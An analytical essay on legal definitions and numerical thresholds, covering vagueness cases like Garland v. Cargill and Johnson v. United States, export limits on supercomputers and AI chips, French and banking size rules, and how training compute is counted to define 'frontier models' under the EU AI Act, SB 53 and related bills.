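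In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Michael Cargill, who had handed over two bump stocks and sued. The majority held that a bump stock does not turn a rifle into a machinegun, because the trigger resets between shots and each shot needs its own function of the trigger. It added that a single function of the trigger does not produce the later shots automatically, because the shooter must also keep pushing the rifle forward. The government had argued that this reading would let people evade the law. Congress restricted machineguns because they spare the shooter certain movements, it said, and bump stocks spare the shooter the same movements. The majority replied that courts do avoid readings that would make a statute useless, but that under its reading the statute still covered ordinary machineguns.

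If the aim was to restrict weapons that fire continuously at high speed, the definition became less effective over time, because Congress had described a mechanism and inventors found another way to get a similar result. ATF tried to correct this by reinterpreting the existing words, but people who had relied on the agency's repeated assurances then suddenly faced prosecution. Leaving the correction to Congress avoided that problem but left the gap open, because Congress did not change the definition.

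### How small is a small motor?

When Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", it avoided the vagueness of "small" by borrowing a definition from industry. The motor must be "general purpose" and have a two-digit "frame number", in accordance with a 1987 publication of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA). The frame number is the height of the shaft above the motor's feet, in inches, multiplied by 16. The department identified three frame sizes, 42, 48 and 56, which correspond to heights of 2.625, 3 and 3.5 inches.

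The department concluded that motors in those frames ranged from 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and in 2010 it set standards for that whole range. NEMA said this went too far. Its publication also sorted motors into "small" and "medium", and NEMA read it as limiting small motors to 1 horsepower, or to 0.75 or 0.5 for some designs. The department answered that the statutory definition contained no horsepower limit. It had also found manufacturers advertising two-digit-frame motors of up to 3 horsepower as general purpose in their catalogues.

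The Fourth Circuit's *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011) upheld the standards by two votes to one. The judges asked only whether the department's reading was permissible, a deferential approach that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The department expected the standards to save enough energy to remove the need for about eight new power plants, and both sides argued on the assumption that the entire rule would fall if the larger motors were outside the definition.

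Strictly speaking, this dispute was about ambiguity, because the statute's reference to the 1987 publication could be read to include or exclude the boundary between small and medium motors. The agency's choice between those readings still produced a usable number where Congress had supplied none.

A later edition of the NEMA publication expanded "general-purpose motor" to include motors with enclosed housings, and the environmental group Earthjustice urged the department to cover them. The department refused because the statute referred to the 1987 edition. That reference also kept the industry from narrowing the law by revising its own publication.

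### The clause that nobody could settle

US federal law bars people with felony convictions from possessing guns. When Samuel Johnson was convicted of breaking this law, the usual maximum sentence was ten years. The Armed Career Criminal Act instead required at least fifteen years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. It listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, along with any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Lawyers call the quoted words the residual clause.

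Judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the defendant's earlier crime and decide whether that was risky enough, instead of looking at what the defendant had actually done. Between 2007 and 2011 the Supreme Court tried four times to explain how to apply this test.

| Case | Earlier crime | Main consideration | Violent felony? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *James* (2007) | Attempted burglary | Risk compared with completed burglary | Yes |
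| *Begay* (2008) | Drunk driving | Whether the crime is typically purposeful, violent and aggressive | No |
| *Chambers* (2009) | Failing to report to prison | Statistics on how often violence occurs | No |
| *Sykes* (2011) | Fleeing the police in a vehicle | Risk, supported by statistics and common sense | Yes |

In each case, the Court decided how to treat one crime but gave lower courts no method for deciding the next. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned possession of a short-barrelled shotgun, and this time the Court struck down the clause. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the Court's attempts to find a meaning in the clause had been "a failed enterprise".

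Courts can strike down vague criminal laws under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. Criminal laws must be definite enough for ordinary people to understand what they prohibit, and they must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The majority in *Sackett* used the same principle as a reason to read the Clean Water Act narrowly, since a landowner can go to prison for negligently polluting covered waters.

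A law doesn't fail this test merely because it has borderline cases, since nearly all laws do. Scalia found two uncertainties in the residual clause that made each other worse. Nobody knew how to identify the ordinary case of a crime, or how much risk in that case was "serious". For example, it was unclear whether someone who tampers with a witness ordinarily offers a bribe or threatens violence. Scalia noted that many criminal laws use phrases such as "substantial risk" without trouble, because juries apply them to what a person did on a particular occasion. Justice Samuel Alito, the only dissenter, would have saved the clause by also applying it to the defendant's actual conduct.

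The majority also rejected the idea that a law is clear enough if some cases plainly fall under it. The Court had once struck down a ban on charging "unjust or unreasonable" prices for groceries, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously have been unjust. In the terms of the heap paradox, a term can have a clear case at one end of the series and still be too vague if it gives officials no guidance across a wide stretch of the middle.

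### Whether vagueness is useful

Legal philosophers disagree about whether lawmakers ever gain anything from vagueness. Timothy Endicott's *The Value of Vagueness* argues that they do, because a precise rule can be just as arbitrary as a vague one. For example, a law that forbade parents to leave a child under twelve alone for more than half an hour would punish parents who left a sensible eleven-year-old for longer, but not those who left a toddler by a pond for five minutes. Under a ban on "neglect", a court could acquit the first parents and convict the second.

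Jeremy Waldron's *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* discusses an old Ohio law that required motorists to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions. To obey it, a driver has to look at the road and the traffic and judge what speed is reasonable, which is what the legislature wanted. In an essay on torture, Waldron adds that some people who demand an exact line have no good claim to one, such as an interrogator who asks precisely how much pain he may inflict and is probably planning to inflict that much.

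In *Vagueness Has No Function in Law* (2001), Roy Sorensen rejects the common argument that vague terms are useful because they let lawmakers leave hard questions to judges who will know more. He argues that more knowledge helps only with relative borderline cases. In an absolute borderline case there is nothing further to find out, so the judge is no better placed than the legislature was, yet has to announce a verdict as if the law supported it. On his view, people credit vagueness with benefits that come from something else, such as a word's generality. The word "vehicle" is useful because it covers both lorries and mopeds, not because nobody can say whether it covers a skateboard.

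The bump stock ruling supports Endicott, since a vaguer ban on weapons that fire continuously might well have covered the device. The proposed 30-day limit for streams does too, since it would protect a stream with 335 days of water but not one with 345. The waters cases are harder to reconcile with Waldron's view. Unlike drivers judging a reasonable speed, landowners can't tell by looking whether their soil significantly affects a lake miles away, and the *Sackett* majority noted that they may need to hire expensive consultants to find out. Vague standards seem to guide people well only when people can see the relevant facts for themselves.

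*Johnson* gives Sorensen only partial support. Four rounds of further thought did not reveal the boundary, but the majority accepted vague standards of risk when juries apply them to real events, which is the kind of use Endicott and Waldron defend. The motor case fits Sorensen better because the benefit came from the agency's power to settle the question, and Congress could have granted that power openly by telling the department to choose a horsepower limit.

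Sorensen seems right that borderline cases themselves do no good. But drafters may still have reason to use vague terms, because it is hard to write a term broad enough to cover unforeseen devices without creating borderline cases. A drafter who accepts borderline cases for the sake of breadth should also say who will decide them.

### What carries over to AI

Some statutes would be unworkable if they left the definition of a key term entirely to later decisions. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that the scope of a law aimed at frontier models would be unacceptably uncertain if the law didn't define them. The paper suggests that a legislature could enact a general definition and let an agency write and update a more detailed one. An agency can act faster than a legislature and may know more about the technology, but its definitions are easier to challenge in court.

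Compute thresholds have the same weakness as the law in the bump stock case. Training compute describes how a developer made a model, much as the function of a trigger describes how a gun fires. If developers find another way to reach the same abilities, a court may well apply the threshold as written and exclude the new models, even if the danger is similar. A threshold based on what a model can do avoids this problem but can be almost as vague as the residual clause. If a policy applies to any model that could give "significant" help to a "typical" attacker, an assessor has to imagine the attacker and decide how much help is significant, with no fixed answer to either question. The risk laws that Scalia considered workable apply to real conduct. A policy could come closer to them by naming the tests, the kind of people who take part in them and the score at which the policy applies. As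 with the NEMA publication, it would also help to name the edition of each test, so that whoever maintains the test can't change the legal threshold by revising it.

The constitutional doctrine against vague laws will probably matter less. American courts apply it most strictly to criminal laws and tolerate more vagueness in civil penalties and business regulation, partly because companies can get legal advice before they act. A large AI developer would have trouble claiming that it was caught unawares, as an ordinary person might be.

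Courts are also slow. The Supreme Court took five cases over eight years to strike down the residual clause, and the meaning of "waters" is still unsettled after more than fifty years. AI developers now release new models every few months, so a model would probably be obsolete by the time an appeals court ruled on whether the law covered it, although the ruling would still guide decisions about later models.

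Company thresholds don't get even this slow correction by courts unless a law or contract lets an outsider enforce them. A company can change its reading of "notably more capable" without hearing from anyone who disagrees. When ATF reversed its position on bump stocks, it had to publish a proposed rule and repudiate its earlier guidance, and Cargill's lawyers could cite the old rulings in court. If a safety team quietly adopts a looser reading of its own policy, outsiders may have no earlier decisions to compare it with.

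## How numerical thresholds have fared in other areas of law

Once people agree on how to count, a numerical threshold leaves almost no borderline cases, so a company's safety team can't quietly reinterpret it as it could a phrase like "notably more capable". But people also know exactly how far they can go before a duty applies, which encourages avoidance, and a fixed number tends to become outdated as technology and prices change. Lawmakers who revise a threshold may be correcting either problem, or they may be giving way to people who simply wanted a different number.

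Three sets of rules have long enough records to tell these causes apart: American limits on exporting supercomputers and AI chips, French labour rules for firms with 50 or more employees, and American rules for large banks.

### Supercomputers

In the 1990s an American company needed a licence to sell a computer above a certain speed to a country such as China or Russia. The Commerce Department rated speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson trace the limit's history in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

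| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Compared with previous limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7× |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7× |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8× |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6× |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× |

The figures from 1996 to February 2000 are for civilian buyers; military buyers faced lower limits. Over the decade the limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about once a year.

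Much of this was a response to ageing. In 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1992 limit would have required a licence to export an ordinary office machine. But a computer doesn't become less useful for weapons work because shops start selling it. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and a machine of that speed could have done the same work ten years later. Supporters of raising the limit argued that no government can control what buyers can get anywhere, and that trying to would only cost American firms sales.

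The limit applied to each computer separately, so buyers could also avoid it by linking many computers that needed no licence into a cluster. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. In August 2000 President Clinton nevertheless set the limit at 28,000, slightly above the 26,000 that the industry expected from widely sold computers early the next year. Clusters weren't a perfect substitute, though. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because the operators had to schedule the work and move the data by hand.

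Congress had tried to make presidents justify these increases by passing a law in 1997 that required a report on each one. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, all the military uses the computers might have, and how those uses would affect national security. The August 2000 report discussed 22 of the 172 military applications that an earlier government-sponsored study had found running on computers up to the new limit.

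The increase of January 2002 looks most like political rewriting. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. President Bush justified the new limit in a report predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found that, as of May, only Unisys was producing such a server and some of the others had no plans to. The President had therefore updated the limit before it was out of date. The State Department answered that clusters had made control impossible anyway, although a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster couldn't match a single high-performance machine.

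By then officials and manufacturers agreed that the measure itself was failing. MTOPS depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly it could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a Commerce Department rule, adds that the old formula counted arithmetic on short numbers. Cheap processors had become good at this arithmetic because multimedia software uses it, so counting it overstated their power for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula therefore rated clusters of ordinary processors as highly as vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

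The new formula counted only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, and it weighted the result by the type of machine:

weighted speed = *w* × peak speed in trillions of operations per second

The weight *w* was 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Under the new limit of 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other machine needed one above 2.5 trillion.

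Changing the measure served the rule's purpose better than raising the limit again would have, because it directed the control at the machines that mattered most. The choice of 0.75 is harder to defend. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that auditors could not determine from the agencies' records why they had chosen that number over the alternatives. Since 2002 the department had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would need no licence under the new limit. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical because computing changed so fast. GAO pointed out that a machine too old for the American government could still have military value to another country.

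The department kept raising the limit. In 2023 it raised it from 29 to 70 because business servers were approaching 29, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The department meant the new limit to leave room for "a few years' growth" and expected no change in the number of licence applications. A limit revised in this way covers only the top of the market, however powerful the computers below it become. This keeps the number of licences manageable and serves one of the policy's aims, protecting American exporters, but it does much less for the other, keeping militarily useful computing from potential adversaries.

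### AI chips

Officials left short numbers out of the 2006 formula because they saw no security benefit in counting them. AI developers now do most of their training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the department needed a different measure when it restricted AI chips in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the aim as protecting national security by restricting certain exports to China. A chip needed a licence if it met both of two conditions:

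1. Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100 chip could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connection ran at 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a connection of only 400 gigabytes per second. It then slowed the connection on the more powerful H100 to make the H800, which scored more than three times the processing limit but needed no licence because its connection was too slow to meet the second condition.

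This was avoidance, not ageing, since the rule was only weeks old when the A800 appeared. The department's rule covered only chips that met both of two tests, so a designer could escape it by failing one, and chose the one that mattered least to customers. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule, and a new measure, the score divided by the chip's area, covered smaller chips that buyers might combine. The revision served the rule's purpose. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under a lower limit of 2,400 that applied to all but the least dense chips. This time the company gave up a lot of processing power. But the rule didn't cover how fast a chip could read its own memory, and the H20 did that faster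 than the H100. Memory speed matters a lot when a trained model is answering questions, so the H20 was good for running models, though weak for training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, then reversed that decision in the summer.

The next change came from a political decision. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a newer and much stronger chip, if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then stopped presuming that it would refuse such licences and began reviewing them case by case. The new policy covered chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the rule gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the H200's score at 15,832 and the MI325X's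 at 20,800, so the rule's drafters very likely checked the MI325X's score before setting the limit at 21,000.

Ageing explains part of this, because better chips had come out since 2022. But the H200 scored more than three times the limit of 4,800, and China's access to comparable chips hadn't grown nearly that much. The department said the change would help preserve American leadership in AI. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, argued that giving up the Chinese market would hurt the United States, while critics wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power. The revision favoured exports over restricting China's computing power, so it changed the rule's purpose more than it corrected the number. The memory limit also didn't close the gap that the H20 had exploited, because it only helped decide which licence applications got the easier review.

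Chinese companies could also get around the limits by renting time abroad on advanced Nvidia chips they couldn't legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. A new Commerce Department rule on overseas access to advanced computing took effect on November 19, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). That correction follows the original purpose of the limits, since a developer can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns. Two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported. For now, that decision affects Nvidia's sales in China more than the 21,000 limit does.

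### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. A firm of that size must, for example, set up a works council, share profits with its staff and prepare a formal plan to protect workers if it makes large layoffs. A firm that grows from 49 to 50 employees therefore takes on these costs by hiring one person. If these costs affect hiring, there should be unusually many firms just below the threshold and unusually few just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

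To measure it, they first estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the threshold. They usually do this by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers of firms well away from the line. Let *N*(*s*) be the actual number of firms with *s* employees and *C*(*s*) the number on the curve. The excess just below the line is then

*B* = Σ [*N*(*s*) − *C*(*s*)], summed over sizes such as 45 to 49.

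Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms at each of those five sizes, or 500 in all, and the records contain 620. The excess is 120 firms, or 1.2 times the number predicted at a single size. A matching shortage just above 50 suggests that those firms would otherwise have been in that range. The estimate depends on the curve and on which sizes the economist leaves out when fitting it, so careful economists try several choices of both.

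*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) goes further by estimating how much the rules cost. In its model, people differ in managerial talent and better managers run larger firms. Some managers who would have employed slightly more than 50 people stop at 49. Those with much larger firms accept the rules but hire fewer people, because each worker costs more. Garicano and colleagues use the excess of firms at 49 employees and the shortage of larger ones, in data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, to estimate that the rules are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

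The loss to the whole economy depends heavily on whether wages can fall. If they can, workers absorb much of the cost and keep their jobs; otherwise, some become unemployed. The published article estimates a loss of 3.4% of GDP with French levels of wage rigidity and 0.8% with fully flexible wages. A 2013 version put the loss at under 1% with flexible wages and over 5% when wages couldn't fall. The bunching shows that firms respond to the threshold, but most of the 3.4% loss comes from an assumption about the labour market. In the 2013 version, workers were the main losers, and the main winners were small firms, which avoid the rules and pay lower wages.

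In 2022 Askenazy, Breda, Moreau and Pecheu questioned the bunching itself, which Garicano and colleagues had measured using the employee numbers in firms' tax returns. They argued that many firms reporting 49 employees had grown past the threshold and under-reported their staff, since payroll records show a much smaller distortion. If they are right, the economy loses less than Garicano and colleagues estimated, because those firms did grow. But their employees may be worse off than the original study implied, because they work for firms above the threshold without getting the protections.

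Both explanations involve avoidance, with some firms limiting their real size and others adjusting the count. Ageing hardly matters here, because a workforce of 50 means much the same as it did decades ago. In 2019 France kept the threshold at 50 but changed how it works. Many duties now apply only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five consecutive years, and officials use a more uniform method to count them. A manager who needs a fiftieth worker for a busy year now has little reason not to hire one, which serves the purpose of sparing small firms. Workers lose out, because a firm can have 80 employees for years before some of the duties begin.

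### Banks with $50 billion in assets

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to reduce the danger that the failure of a large institution would pose to the financial system. The Act told the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These included stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession, and rules on how much cash and easily sold assets it must hold.

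Banks report their assets every quarter, so everyone knew which banks were above the threshold. Some took care to stay below it, including New York Community Bancorp, which spent years just under $50 billion. Many regulators also thought the threshold was too low. Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo suggested in 2014 that $100 billion might be better, because the compliance costs for smaller banks outweighed the gains in safety.

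In 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. Adjusting for inflation since 2010 would have raised it only to about $58 billion. Banks had lobbied for relief from the stricter standards. Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, told the Senate in 2015 that his bank's business was low-risk and didn't warrant them. The new law still let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, but in 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed many of them for those banks too.

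Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, which was four times the old threshold but still below the new one of $250 billion. In March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and it failed. To protect deposits above the insurance limit, regulators declared that the failure threatened the whole financial system, which was the danger Congress had written the rule to address.

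The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by vice chair for supervision Michael Barr, put much of the blame on the bank's managers and on supervisors who acted too slowly. But it also found that the changes after 2018 had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Under the earlier liquidity rule, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

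Others thought the threshold had made little difference, including Barr's predecessor Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes, and Barney Frank. Frank had co-written the 2010 law and by 2023 was a director of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. They had a point, since the stress tests of the time assumed very low interest rates and Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble because rates had risen. Also, Signature and First Republic, the third large bank to fail that spring, had no holding company, so the standards wouldn't have applied to them whichever threshold was in force.

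Some increase from $50 billion probably served the law's purpose, but the evidence for going as high as $250 billion was weak. Total assets were only a rough proxy for the danger. Silicon Valley Bank had tripled in size in two years, and about 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. A threshold that also counted uninsured deposits or rapid growth could have covered Silicon Valley Bank without covering every bank of the same size.

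### How a training-compute limit compares

| Threshold | Cost of staying under | How fast it ages | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer exports | Low for buyers able to run a cluster | Very fast | Easy to rate a machine, hard to see its use abroad |
| AI chip exports | A redesign, with some loss of performance | Fast | Easy to test a chip, hard to trace who uses it |
| 50 employees | Lost growth, or the risk of a false report | Hardly at all | Moderate, because records can disagree |
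| Bank assets | Lost growth | Slowly, with inflation | Easy |
| Training compute | Small near the line, large far above it | Very fast | Moderate, because the developer holds the records |

Performance improves only gradually with compute, so a developer who had planned to exceed a compute limit by 1% could stay just under it and lose almost nothing, but one who wanted to use ten times the limit would have to give up a much better model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as harder to manipulate than other technical measures, such as the size of the training data. If the duties triggered by a compute limit are mainly reports and tests, they also cost little compared with training, so most large developers will probably accept them. A bunching study won't be able to confirm this, because far too few developers are near any such limit to form a curve.

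The greater danger is that a compute limit becomes outdated. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have improved language models as much as doubling compute every nine months would have. At that rate, after three years a developer could stay under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and still train a model that would once have taken 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The MTOPS limit on supercomputers doubled only about once a year. As computers improved, that limit covered more ordinary machines, so exporters complained and presidents raised it. Better algorithms instead let capable models fall below a compute limit, and their developers have no reason to ask anyone to lower it.

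Training compute is easier to check than exported computers, whose buyers may be in countries that refuse inspections. Regulators can verify how much compute a model used once training is over. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring it. Most estimates cover only the final run of the main training phase, while the EU's AI Act also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. Two honest developers could therefore report different totals for the same work, much as a French firm can have 49 employees in one set of records and more in another.

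## "Frontier model": how training compute is counted and how the number ages

A developer usually has to add up the operations used to train a model and compare the total with the number in the law to find out whether it is legally a "frontier model". Most laws and bills use either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. They differ more in which operations they count and in the other conditions for the heavier duties to apply.

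### Definitions in law and in draft

The 10²⁶ threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that no model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ when the order appeared. It argues that neither 10²⁶ nor the EU's lower limit of 10²⁵ has a strong technical basis. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have still adopted 10²⁶. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the number to a government decree, which also uses 10²⁶.

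Most drafters in Congress have also kept the 10²⁶ threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that uses it, as does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the act on July 23, and Transformer reported in December that Trahan had revised it. Anthropic (2026) suggested a lower threshold, 10²⁵, in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for legislators.

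| Text | Training compute (FLOP) | Further tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | Developer may show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Strictest duties only for developers with $500 million in revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Follows California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Follows California |
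| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | Other conditions set by decree |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Duties increase with revenue and AI spending |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research |

In the EU, a model above the compute threshold is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was close to the leaders in 2023 and is far behind them now, so its developer has a better case for an exemption each year even though the threshold hasn't changed. The American definitions contain no such comparison, so under SB 53 a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will still be a frontier model when it is ten years old.

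The financial tests decide which companies face the heavier duties. SB 53 looks only at revenue, so a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing would avoid the strictest duties however large its models were. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because a "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and also have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Anthropic's proposal avoids the problem because either revenue or spending is enough. In the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, a company with $50 million or less in revenue wasn't a "frontier developer" at all, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

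A financial test can also age, as New York's did. The original RAISE Act covered models whose training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It separately covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In March 2026 the legislature replaced both provisions with California's wording.

Removing the cost floor probably made the law more durable. If a chip performs 400 trillion operations per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. On a chip twice as fast at the same price, the same training would cost about $69 million, so an identical model would have fallen outside the law because computing had become cheaper. Removing the distillation clause had the opposite effect, because the clause addressed one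 of the main ways to get a capable model without a large training run. The amendments do at least spare developers from working with a different definition in each state.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows the size of a language model and of its training data can estimate the compute of its main training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, so the total is about 6 operations per parameter per token.

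Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × (1.1 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is 1% below the European line. For comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the line.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters go into the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

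A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they sustained. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. This method suits a developer with good logs or a regulator with access to a data centre's records, while outsiders more often rely on the formula.

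The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models accept either method, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. That tolerance is reasonable for a quantity people measure in powers of ten, but it matters near the threshold. A developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ for a model that used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

### Which operations count

The developer in the example has so far counted only the main run. Suppose it also used a larger model to write some of the training text, and afterwards improved its own model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because no parameters are adjusted. Reinforcement learning takes about 8, with 2 for the attempt and 6 for the learning, if the model learns from everything it generates.

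| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---:|
| Main training run | 6 × 150 billion × 11 trillion | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Synthetic text from a model with 400 billion parameters | 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 150 billion × 0.5 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 11.3 × 10²⁴ |

If the developer counts everything, the model is 13% above the European line.

The AI Act requires the larger total, which also includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. An annex to the Commission's guidelines exempts compute used only to test the model, or to generate synthetic data that is already public. The second exception is practical, because a developer who downloads a public dataset often can't know how much compute went into it. But it means that two identical models can have different totals depending on who generated the text.

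The American texts are less explicit. The codified version of SB 53, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same list, and neither text mentions synthetic data. Both say the total "includes" or "shall include" the listed items, so a court could treat the list as complete or as a set of examples. The wording is ambiguous rather than vague, and one more sentence in the statute would settle which reading is correct.

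Neither list mentions experiments either. Before a large run, developers train many small models to find good settings, and they sometimes abandon a run that goes badly. There is a good argument for not counting this compute, since a discarded model passes none of its parameters to the finished one. But the developer still uses what it learned from these runs, which may be why the final run needed so little compute.

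It can also be unclear whose operations count. Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to pass the limit. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP makes it a frontier model, but on a literal reading it has no frontier developer, because neither company used more than 10²⁶ FLOP itself. The FRONTIER Act less clearly requires a company to have passed the limit by itself, so a court could more easily hold the second company responsible.

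Under the Commission's guidelines, as a rough guide, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The second company in the example used 22%, so it would not take on those duties. This threshold spares the many businesses that make small adjustments to existing models, but a small amount of well-chosen training can sometimes substantially change what a model can do.

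Developers sometimes combine the parameters of two trained models into one, which raises the question of how to count the merged model's training compute. If the count is meant to include everything that contributed to a model's abilities, the totals for the two original models should be added. But the sum may overstate the merged model's abilities, because a merger of two models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each is rarely as capable as a single model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The American texts refer to changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, and contain no rule for cases where there are two.

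In all these totals, an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers, even though it costs less. A developer who switches to shorter numbers can therefore reach a legal limit on a smaller budget. American export rules for chips adjust for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes, but the definitions of frontier models do not. The American definitions count both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act names only floating-point operations. This difference could matter if developers came to train large models mostly with integers.

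### Capability that the count misses

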